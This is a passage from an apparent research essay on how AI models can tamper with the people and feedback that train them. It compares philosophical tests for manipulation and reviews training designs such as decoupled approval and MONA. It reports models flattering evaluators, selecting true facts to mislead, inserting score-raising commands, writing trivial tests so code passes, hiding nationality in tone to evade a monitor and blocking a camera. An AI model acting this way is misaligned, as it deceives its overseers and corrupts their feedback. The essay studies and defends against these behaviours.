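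If her new understanding of the images belongs to J while she is judging this answer, and to H only if she retains it, then so does the false rule about 100 millimetres. In both cases, she draws a conclusion about this crack from a general belief she has just acquired, so redrawing the line between J and H would allow both influences or neither. Carroll and colleagues found a similar dilemma with changing preferences, where every objective they compared was either too permissive or too cautious.

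Designers could narrow the rule further by excluding only the influence that passes through the reader's mood, while still allowing influence through her beliefs. Her mood has no bearing on the length of the crack, so excluding its influence wouldn't make her score less accurate, provided the designers could tell how much of the score came from it. This would deal with flattery, but not with answers that teach her something false.

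A change in the reader's beliefs, even a lasting one, is therefore not tampering in itself. Designers can keep her beliefs out of the score if a measurement or a proof can supply it. But when the score has to come from her judgement, some of her beliefs must be free to change, and an answer that corrects her will often have to change her standing beliefs too. The lesson about the images and the false rule can both take her to 0.9 by the same route, so to reward only the lesson, designers have to examine how each answer changed her mind.

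## Tests that separate informing a reader from manipulating one

Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several tests that might separate the lesson about crack images from the false rule about crack growth. We can restate five of them as questions about causes and effects.

Six answers will show how the tests differ. Each raises its own score by changing what the engineer thinks or feels.

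- **Sound calculation:** The model works out the stress in the cracked beam from the figures in the file and shows every step.
- **Vivid warning:** It correctly puts the chance of failure within a year at 1 in 50, and describes the beam breaking under a school bus.
- **Misleading selection:** It truthfully reports that the crack did not grow between the last three inspections, but leaves out that the bridge carried no lorries during that time. She concludes that the crack has stopped growing, which is false.
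- **Honest mistake:** It misreads the scale on a photograph and reports a crack of 60 millimetres instead of 90.
- **Flattery:** It praises her last report, then gives a mediocre assessment.
- **Argument about standards:** It argues that her usual safety margin suits bridges that go two years between inspections, and that a smaller margin is reasonable if someone measures the crack every month. The argument is good, and she changes her standard.

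### Truth: would she have believed it anyway?

Under the truth test, an answer informs the engineer only if she would not have formed the belief had it been false. Robert Nozick built a condition like this into his theory of knowledge in 1981. Let X be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let B(x) be 1 if she would believe the claim when X = x. The belief passes if

B(1) = 1 and B(0) = 0

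To apply the test, we imagine changing the crack and letting everything that depends on it change too, including the inspection file, the model's answer and her checks. The sound calculation passes because, if the crack had been longer, the file would have contained a larger figure, the calculated stress would have been higher, and she would have thought the beam less safe. The rule about crack growth fails because she believes it although it is false.

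A belief can pass the test either because the model would write a different answer if the facts were different, or because the engineer would catch a false answer by checking it. A dishonest model can therefore pass because its reader is careful. Changing the file while holding the answer fixed isolates the effect of the engineer's checks.

The misleading selection shows that the test has to cover the conclusions the reader draws as well as the sentences she reads. Every sentence in that answer is true, and the model might have written something else if any had been false. But she also concludes that the crack has stopped growing, and that conclusion fails the test.

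*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a harder case. Someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To gain his victim's trust, he spends the time giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily verify. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin argues that the man was manipulating her throughout, although what he told her was true. A model could likewise give accurate assessments for a year to gain the engineer's trust for a single false one, and every assessment before the false one would pass.

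### Reasons: did the influence work through her reasoning?

Many philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or damages it. To apply this test to the bridge diagram, we would have to split the engineer's standing state, H, into her beliefs and her mood. An influence would be acceptable if it reached her judgement through her weighing of evidence, as the sound calculation does. Flattery works through her mood instead.

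Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups most definitions of manipulation under three headings: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

If bypassing reason means avoiding it altogether, almost nothing counts as manipulation except hypnosis or subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. Flattery wouldn't count, since the engineer still reads and thinks about the answer. If it means any influence that is not itself a reason, too much counts. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may tell smokers nothing new, yet few people would call them manipulative. Similarly, the school bus adds nothing to the figure of 1 in 50, but it may help the engineer give that figure the weight it deserves. We could count fitting emotions as part of reasoning, but then we would need to decide which emotions fit, which is close to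 the question we started with.

On trickery accounts, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or an unsuitable emotion. These accounts handle the school bus case better, because fear in proportion to a real risk is not faulty. They also cover the misleading selection, even though the engineer reasons quite well from what she has read. But philosophers disagree about whether the state must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator only has to think it is. Trickery accounts also don't cover nagging or emotional blackmail, which work by making refusal unpleasant. A model that disputed every low score until the engineer gave in would be using pressure, even if it never misled her.

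Gorin argues that manipulation need not harm anyone's reasoning. In one of his examples, a doctor doesn't want to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she refuses it. Both statements are true, but the doctor has exploited a known weakness in how people respond to risk.

In another of Gorin's cases, which involves no such weakness, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows that voters don't. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and enacts her unpopular climate policies. If the popular policies were also the right ones, the voters had good reasons to support her and acted on them, but Gorin still thinks she manipulated them. He writes that manipulators care whether a reason works, so they will use a good one whenever it works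 best.

Someone could reply that the voters' reasons were good but incomplete, because the candidate hid a plan they would have wanted to know about. That seems right to me about the election, and it suggests a different test, which is what people would think of an influence once they knew about it.

### Endorsement: would she accept the influence if she understood it?

Noggle's survey quotes a partial definition by Alan Strudler, on which manipulation changes behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Robert Goodin tests whether the influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's presumed will. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

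We can express the idea by adding a variable D to the diagram. D is 1 if someone explains to the engineer how each part of the answer affected her, and 0 if nobody does. We then compare her judgement in the two cases. Her confidence in the sound calculation should stay the same when she learns that her confidence came from the steps she checked. If she learns that praise added 2 points to the score she gave, she will probably take them off.

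However, an influence that still works after it is disclosed can be manipulative. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues against defining manipulation as hidden influence, and borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. A father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, which can happen even if his method is obvious to her.

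The daughter may well resent what he did, so we could ask whether she approves of the influence instead of whether it survives, though the influence can produce approval too. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but is sincerely content, and she would now approve of the influence even if someone explained everything to her.

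Asking people before the influence avoids this problem but creates another. Before the engineer read the argument about standards, she might have refused to let anyone talk her into a smaller margin, for reasons that the argument answers.

Both versions of the test wrongly classify an honest mistake as manipulation. Once the reader learns that the model misread the scale, she drops the belief and would not approve of having relied on it.

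### Aim: why does the answer contain what it contains?

According to Klenk, manipulators are careless about whether their method of influence reveals reasons for the other person to think or act as the manipulator wants. In a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. One of his examples is a person who shares fake news to show that they belong to a group. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they don't choose the story in order to reveal reasons.

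This test concerns the causes of the answer rather than its effects. We would change what earns a high score, keep what would inform the engineer the same, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on what earns a high score rather than only on what would inform the engineer.

Aim matters most when facts have to be left out, as in an answer about two hundred photographs, which can't describe them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey argues that influence can be manipulative even when some influence is inevitable. A man on a crowded underground train is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. The survey uses this example to answer defenders of "nudges", which steer people through the way choices are presented, who sometimes argue that inevitable influence cannot be manipulative.

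Ward and colleagues have given a causal definition of deception that depends partly on aim. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about the proposition, and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. In the game where a weak signaller bluffs to avoid an attack, bluffing earns 2.9 on average and honesty earns 2.8. If the target never attacked, whatever the signaller did, bluffing would still earn 2.9 but honesty would earn 3, so the signaller would switch to honesty. Preventing the attack was therefore its reason for bluffing. The definitions of belief and intention refer only to behaviour, so the test doesn't require inspecting the signaller's internal workings.

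We could apply the same procedure to the bridge model by freezing the engineer's mood at the level the praise produced. If the model would then leave out the praise, it had included it to improve her mood. But if we froze her confidence at the level the lesson about images produced, an honest model might leave out the lesson too. Teaching and deceiving both involve an intention to change the reader's mind, so we need the other two conditions to tell them apart.

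This definition is useful, but it doesn't cover all manipulation. The misleading selection counts as deception even though it contains no false sentence, as long as the model doesn't believe the crack has stopped growing. The honest mistake doesn't count, because the model believes its own figure. Flattery may not count either, since it can make the engineer more generous without giving them a false belief.

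The aim test is awkward to apply to a model trained on scores. Noggle's survey describes an algorithm that tries variations of a website and keeps whatever makes people buy or vote as its owners want. It may end up with methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, though it has no human-like intentions. Some philosophers suggest that manipulation needs no intention, others that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, and others that the designers are at fault for taking too little care. On Klenk's account, the algorithm manipulates in the full sense if it chooses its methods without regard for reasons.

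Policy-gradient training is much like that algorithm because it reinforces whatever scored well. A strict reading of Klenk's condition would then make every answer manipulative, including the sound calculation. We could relax the condition to accept a passage that scored well because it revealed a reason. But to check that, we would have to find out how the passage affected her, so we would need the reasons test again.

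### Process: was the change of values legitimate?

The truth test is hard to apply to the argument about standards, because a safety margin is partly a decision about how much risk to accept. Nora Ammann's work on value change suggests asking instead whether the process that changed a person's values was legitimate.

The question matters only when the old and new values recommend different things. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every set of preferences the person might come to have. If monthly measurements were the best plan under both the engineer's old margin and her new one, we could judge the answer by either. The choice of margin would matter if the old one required closing the bridge.

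There is no agreed list of what makes a process legitimate. A reasonable start would be to require that the engineer had time to think, could look for objections, and could change her mind again. We can add a causal condition, modelled on the truth test, that she would have rejected the argument if it had been bad. Flattery that loosens her standards fails this condition because it would have worked just as well with a worse argument or none.

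Still, a series of legitimate changes can add up to steering. Suppose that over a year the model gives her twenty good arguments for smaller margins and never mentions the equally good arguments for larger ones. She examines each argument carefully and is right to find it persuasive. To notice the steering, someone would have to know which arguments the model left out.

A manipulative process can also serve a good cause. In one of the survey's examples, a woman has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her when she is tempted to go back. Many people would think the friend was justified but wish he had found another way. A bad process therefore counts against an influence but doesn't always settle whether the influence was wrong.

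### Six answers compared

In the table, we assume that the model chose the misleading selection and the flattery to raise its score, and gave the other four answers to inform the reader.

| Answer | Truth | Reasons | Endorsement | Aim | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound calculation | pass | pass | pass | pass | no change of values |
| Vivid warning | pass | disputed | probably pass | pass | depends on whether fear alone changes how much risk she accepts |
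| Misleading selection | fail | disputed | fail | fail | no change of values |
| Honest mistake | fail | pass | fail | pass | no change of values |
| Flattery | fail | fail | probably fail | fail | fail, if her standards change |
| Argument about standards | unclear | pass | pass afterwards, perhaps not before | pass | pass, if she was free to reject it |

The tests give different results because they cover different parts of the causal history. The difference is clearest for an honest mistake, which fails the truth and endorsement tests but passes the reasons and aim tests. The first two depend on whether the reader's belief holds up to scrutiny, and the other two on how she came to hold it. Both results are useful to designers, who want a wrong crack length to lose points on the merit route but don't need to treat it as tampering.

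The disputed entries come from the reasons test, whose result depends on which account of reasoning one accepts. The engineer reasons correctly from the misleading selection, so nothing has bypassed her reasoning, but she still ends up with a faulty belief.

The aim column matches ordinary judgements about manipulation in all six cases, but this is less impressive than it looks because I stipulated the aims. If I had stipulated that the model gave the sound calculation purely for the score, the same answer, word for word, would fail, and the engineer could not tell the difference by reading it.

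Combining the tests doesn't remove the difficulty. If an answer had to pass all five, designers would risk rejecting good arguments about standards, and if passing one were enough, honest-looking preparation for a later lie would get through. Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Felicia Ackerman argues that no feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and Shlomo Cohen treats it as a matter of resemblance to clear cases. Barnhill's advice to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable seems the most useful for training. Designers can decide that praise should earn no points and that false conclusions should lose points without settling what manipulation is.

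### Acceptable routes in research on discrimination

Researchers who study discrimination with causal diagrams have a similar problem. Suppose an applicant's sex influences which university department they apply to, and some departments admit a smaller share of their applicants. Sex then affects admission through the choice of department. Whether this is discrimination depends on whether we consider that route legitimate.

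In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues introduced the term "resolving variable" for a variable that sex influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If choice of department is a resolving variable, we accept the route through it. Discrimination remains only if a route leads from sex to admission without passing through any resolving variable.

Once someone has marked the resolving variables, checking the diagram is mechanical. But the diagram and the admissions data don't determine which variables to mark. Two people might agree on every arrow and number and still disagree about whether to mark choice of department, because one thinks schools wrongly discourage girls from certain subjects. Someone has to make this decision before applying the mathematics, as was also true of Bob's changing preferences.

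In the bridge evaluation, marking the engineer's beliefs as resolving, but not her mood, would exclude only the influence that passes through her mood. It would still let in the false rule about cracks. Marking nodes is therefore too coarse. Someone has to judge the content of each change in belief, and the five tests are attempts to specify how.

### What an evaluator can measure

The truth test is the easiest to apply to a model. Designers can give it several copies of the inspection file with different crack lengths and see whether its conclusion changes as it should. They can then show each answer to a different engineer and record what she concludes. This would expose a model that reassures everyone, whatever tactics it uses. The test works only for facts that designers know and can vary, so it cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

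Recent studies have mostly measured something closer to the reasons test. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and they separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. To measure process harm in their public-policy experiments, they used a language model to search the persuading model's replies for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, hostility to outsiders, doubt about one's surroundings, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the persuading model to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal.

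Such counts are easy to make and show what a model tends to do. But the list omits flattery and the selective use of true facts, and a vivid, accurate warning might be counted as an appeal to fear. The extra cues also had no clear effect in the public-policy experiments, where the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while hostility to outsiders and doubt about one's surroundings correlated with more, though the team did not correct for the number of correlations it tested.

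Akbulut and colleagues' outcome measure has the opposite weakness, because legitimate arguments can produce the same changes in belief and behaviour as manipulation. They therefore call what they recorded "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. If an answer moved the engineer from 0.5 to 0.9, this measure would not show whether she had learned something or been tricked.

Shen and colleagues separate describing an influence from judging it. They first ask how hidden it is, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the person. They then ask who benefits, how vulnerable the person is and whether the result is reversible. An influence need not have every feature to count as manipulation. The test can therefore cover a model that manipulates people for their own good, which a measure based only on harm would miss.

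A recent experiment resembles the endorsement test, though its designers did not present it that way. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a language model for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the chat interface identified the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation and explained how these might affect them. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the model's objective than the beliefs of people who got no explanations.

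Most of the influence therefore depended on people not knowing about it, much as Strudler's definition suggests. But every participant faced a manipulative model, so the result doesn't show how much the same warnings would weaken honest advice. A warning that makes people distrust everything would make the sound calculation fail too, and Smith and colleagues note that badly calibrated warnings can cause excessive distrust. An evaluation could include both honest and manipulative answers, ask engineers for a score before and after an explanation, and check that only the manipulative answers lose points.

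Designers can test what a model is aiming for by changing what it believes about its evaluator, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. If copies of the bridge model praised the engineer only when they believed that she rewarded praise, they were probably praising her to raise their score. Adaptation alone doesn't show manipulation, though, because good teachers also adapt to their readers. A model that replaced equations with diagrams for an engineer who preferred diagrams would be adapting in order to inform her.

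The process test is the hardest to turn into a measurement, because it concerns what the engineer could have considered as well as what she did consider. A partial check is to give two groups of engineers the argument for a smaller margin, and also give one group the best case against it, written by someone other than the model. If both groups still accepted the smaller margin several weeks later, their change of mind would be less likely to depend on what the model had left out.

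## Ways of arranging evaluation to remove tampering routes

Any test for manipulation will miss some cases, and a model trained against the test may learn to exploit them. Designers can instead rearrange the evaluation so that tampering earns the model no reward, even if no one detects it. They can change which output the engineer scores, how many later scores count towards an answer, who reads the next answer, or whether training uses readers' reactions.

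### Scoring one output and carrying out another

Suppose the bridge model draws two outputs for each question, independently from the same distribution. The system carries out the first, A, including any commands in it. The engineer receives the second, K, as a proposal and scores it, but nobody runs its commands. The system then updates the model using her score for K. If A contains a command that adds points to the log, K gets those points, even though K might not contain such a command.

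Uesato and colleagues call this decoupled approval. Their policy-gradient version, from 2020, uses the update

Δθ = α d ∇θ log πθ(K | s)

Here s is the situation and d is the score for K as it reaches the training program, after any tampering by A. Suppose the tampering adds an amount c that does not depend on K, so that d = δ(K) + c, where δ(K) is the genuine score. Because A and K are independent, the average update splits in two:

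E[d ∇ log π(K)] = E[δ(K) ∇ log π(K)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(K)]

The last factor is zero, as it was when the engineer's belief was frozen, so only the genuine scores affect the average update. In ordinary training, A and K are the same output, so the second term doesn't split, and training reinforces commands that add points.

An example with invented figures shows the cancellation. The model produces two outputs equally often. One is a careful assessment that deserves a 6. The other is a careless assessment that deserves a 3 and contains a command that adds 4 points to the next score in the log.

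| | Score for the careful output | Score for the careless output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Decoupled, when the system carries out the careful output | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Decoupled, when the system carries out the careless output | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Ordinary training favours the careless output by 1 point, whereas decoupled training favours the careful one by 3 points, the real difference between them, whichever output the system carries out. A command that overwrote the score with a 10 would not fit the formula, but it would give every proposal the same score. It would therefore slow learning without misdirecting it, unless nearly every output contained one.

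Decoupling leaves the arrow A→F in place, since commands in A can still reach the log, but it cuts the link between the output that tampers and the output that training reinforces. It protects less well against a falsified inspection file. If A changes the crack length in the table to 9 millimetres, the engineer will score a reassuring proposal higher and a correct one lower. The distortion then depends on K, so it no longer cancels. The engineer would still need a copy of the file that the model cannot edit.

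Uesato and colleagues tested the method on their apple-gathering agent, which can change its feedback by moving blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true one by more than 10. "Approval" here means feedback on how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent therefore needs to maximise only the approval of its next action.

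| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards, which the blocks could not distort | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. With policy gradients, the decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from them.

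Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when tampering fell from 78% to 18%. That step changed the feedback as well as the learning method. The approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on true rewards, not from a person, so it reflected unusually good information about the future. The approval agents threw blocks they came across on the way to an apple but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

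The method makes a real supervisor's job harder because she has to predict the effects of proposals that nobody carries out. The simulated agents also trained for about 100 million steps, which would require far more feedback than people could give.

For written answers, the main weakness is that the engineer has to read K in order to score it. Praise in K reaches her even though nobody runs K's commands, so the distortion is now c(K), and its contribution to the average update is

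E[c(K) ∇ log π(K)] = ∇ Σ π(K) c(K)

This pushes the model towards proposals that make their own reader more lenient, just as ordinary training does. Such praise is one of the "self-aggrandizing actions" that Uesato and colleagues exclude from their guarantee. They say that even their simulated room may not satisfy the assumption behind the proof, but they suspect that decoupling may still work if the policy rarely chooses such actions. With text, however, almost any answer affects how its own reader judges it, so the exclusion covers almost every answer.

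### One-step optimisation with far-sighted approval

The approval agents did not seek out the blocks because training credited each action only with the approval it received. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this part of the design. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step i with its own reward and all later ones, perhaps with a discount γ:

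rᵢ + γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA credits it only with

rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose the bridge model first writes a plan for measuring the crack and later assesses the beam from the measurements. If training credits the plan with the later score, the model could gain by choosing measuring points that make a reassuring assessment easy to defend. Under MONA, the plan's reward depends only on the engineer's opinion of the plan, not on the later score. The plan still affects the later assessment, so the arrow between them remains.

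Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. It keeps its incentives on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. It may therefore gain by persuading the engineer that a bad plan is good, and the flattering first paragraph raises its score as much as before. MONA changes nothing for a single answer with a single score, because the simple policy-gradient update already ignores later scores.

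The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, two of them with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and its code passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

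In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way avoided the penalties but scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, so the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

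The monitor seems to have mattered less than the design suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a grid where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn 2. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. The approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some number of steps still gave good performance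 without blocking.

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a separate, frozen model decided after reading the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary. They conclude that approval should reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, rather than what happens when someone follows it.

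The engineer could judge a plan far better by waiting six months for new measurements than by reading it, but a score that depends on those measurements gives the model a reason to influence them. If she scores the plan without them, she has to rely on foresight, and any good plan she cannot understand will lose points. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which expert players at first took for a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

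Good approval may also be hard to learn. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) revisits the grid and confirms from the original released results a hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with perfect approval. In small pilot runs with approval that a model had learned, the best version also produced no hacking. That result is less impressive because the agent did the intended task of getting a box into the hole in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

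### New readers and new models

MONA stops training from rewarding an answer for changing how the engineer scores the next one. Designers can also remove that influence by giving each answer to an engineer who has read none of the earlier ones. This removes the step H₁→H₂ from the path A₁→E₁→H₁→H₂→J₂→R₂, as long as the engineers don't discuss the answers with each other. It also prevents reassuring answers from gradually making an engineer more receptive to reassurance, which can happen even if the model has no incentive to cause it.

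Using a different reader for each answer can mean that influence within a single answer is rewarded more reliably. If one engineer reads every answer, flattery in the first gives it no advantage, because it also raises the scores she gives the later ones. If four engineers each read one answer, only the answer containing the flattery gets the extra points, and training reinforces the flattery every time.

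New readers also haven't learned anything from earlier answers. An engineer who had learned to read magnetic-particle images from one good answer would have scored the next one more accurately, but her replacement has to learn this from scratch. Different engineers have different standards, so some of the difference between two answers' scores will come from who read them. Designers could reduce this noise by having several people score each answer, but people who know about cracked beams are scarce.

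Designers could protect the scorer from the answer itself by dividing the work between two engineers. One would list the answer's claims and evidence in plain words, and the other would score the list. The second engineer would never see the praise, so it could not put her in a generous mood. She would still see the false rule about cracks, because it is one of the claims. The praise might also lead the first engineer, who reads the whole answer, to list the claims more favourably.

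Another suggestion is to have a model summarise what an answer seems meant to make its reader believe, and show the engineer this summary first. If the summary includes the claim that cracks stop growing at 100 millimetres, she can look it up or choose not to read the answer. This assumes that learning how an argument would change her mind affects her less than the argument itself. The assumption is plausible for emotional appeals but less so for a short false claim, which has much the same effect in a summary. Checking the summary might also take as long as reading the answer, and the summarising model could be wrong or open to manipulation.

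Designers can replace the model as well as the readers. They collect a round of ratings, retire the model that wrote the answers, and use the ratings to train a new one from the same starting point. Anthropic has trained assistants this way, though its purpose was to collect more ratings of high-scoring answers. Replacing the model might seem to make learning from people safe, because the people whose beliefs a model has changed never reward that same model.

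This removes the incentive to influence the engineer across rounds. If the first model convinces her that long cracks are harmless, her later scores train the second model, so the first gains nothing from having changed her mind. But she may rate hundreds of answers within a round, and if training credits an early answer with her later ratings, the incentive returns. To remove it, designers would have to count each rating only towards the answer it rates or give every answer a new reader.

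Replacing the model with a fresh one does not stop an answer from influencing its own rating. If the first model's praise raises a rating, the second model learns from that rating to flatter too, even though the first gained nothing from this in later rounds. An engineer's false belief about cracks can pass to each new model through her ratings in the same way. Replacing the model removes an incentive but leaves the feedback loop in place. The fixation on goblins passed similarly between successive models at OpenAI.

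The arrangement also requires a full training run for every round. It rules out methods in which a person corrects a system while it is working, because no feedback can reach the system until the round is over.

### Opposing arguments

Debate and critique are meant to help the engineer judge the answer in front of her, which new readers and new models don't do. In a debate, two models argue for opposite conclusions, and the one she finds more convincing gets the higher score. In a critique, a second model looks for faults in a single answer before she scores it. Uesato and colleagues mention debate as one way to make a supervisor's task easier.

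Both methods keep every arrow in the diagram and add a new source of text leading into E, written by a model with a reason to expose tampering. If one side claims that cracks in this steel stop growing at 100 millimetres, the other can win by pointing to a 140-millimetre crack in the inspection records. If one side reports that the crack did not grow between inspections, the other can add that no lorries crossed the bridge during that time. In both cases, the reply gives the engineer something she can check. Flattery is harder to answer this way, because an opponent may do better by flattering her too.

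How much a reply helps depends on what she already believes. Suppose she starts 90% confident that the beam is safe, or odds of 9 to 1. An opponent then shows her a growth measurement that is 18 times as likely if the beam is unsafe. If she gives it full weight, the odds become 9 to 18, and her confidence falls to 33%. If she distrusts unwelcome evidence and treats it as only 3 times as likely, the odds become 9 to 3, and she remains 75% confident in the wrong answer. A colleague who started at 50% would end at about 5% or 25%, so the right side would win either way.

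Debate works by changing the reader's beliefs, and a biased reader's beliefs have to change the most. A rule that blocked all influence through H would preserve both her bias and her good judgment.

Two experiments from 2026 are relevant here, though neither was a full debate. Smith and colleagues gave people explanations of a manipulative model's tactics, a kind of critique, and this removed most of the model's influence. But when Dutta and Moharir challenged the verdicts of model judges, most of the reversals they could compare with human preferences moved away from those preferences.

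The difference may come partly from the judges, since one study used people and the other used models. But the explanations described something that was really happening, while many of the challenges only expressed doubt or claimed that experts disagreed. A critic that earns points whenever the score changes could learn to unsettle the engineer without informing her. Designers could reward the critic only for faults that she confirms in the file, and include some sound answers to see whether it invents faults in them.

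Opposing arguments take longer to read, which is a problem if she already has too little time to check the file. Two copies of the same model may also share a mistake. If both have wrongly learned that long cracks are harmless, neither will challenge the claim.

### Keeping consequences out of training

All these arrangements still train on somebody's reaction to an answer. The predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues would instead learn from a fixed dataset. In the bridge diagram, training it this way removes J→R but leaves A→E and E→H.

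The central requirement is that nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice of which trained version to keep may favour a predictor because of what happens, or what someone expects to happen, when people use its answers. For example, developers could not train ten versions, try them with engineers for a month, and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. That version might have won by influencing what the engineers did.

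The predictor can still estimate what would happen if it published a certain forecast, and training can correct that estimate against the fixed data. A separate program, the guardrail, withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses relabellings of the future. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities assigned before any data arrived. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question about y given x,

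Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling the predictors in this way leaves the probability of each update the same.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the published probability of a rise is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 5 by forecasting a likely rise whenever it is below 5 and a likely fall whenever it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, so an accuracy test would not detect the steering. But swapping up and down is a permitted relabelling, and it turns a pull towards 5 into a pull towards −5. A consequence-invariant predictor would have to treat the two alike, so it cannot steer towards 5 from every starting point. It could still steer towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.

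The safety result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm beyond a set limit even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

When untrained predictors are grouped so that those in each group have nearly equal training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

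The proof is only a few lines long, so the strength of the result depends on how well one can argue that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before severe harm results. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative and say the theorem does not assume independence.

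However, this estimate depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. A predictor that had learned one false generalisation, for instance that a reassuring phrase is always harmless, might make all 10,000 mistakes because of it. The relevant share could then be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In reply to a related worry, Bengio and colleagues say that large errors of this kind would raise the training loss and put the predictor in a different group. That helps only if the training questions include enough cases where the generalisation fails, though Bengio and colleagues do require training to give some weight to questions about safety.

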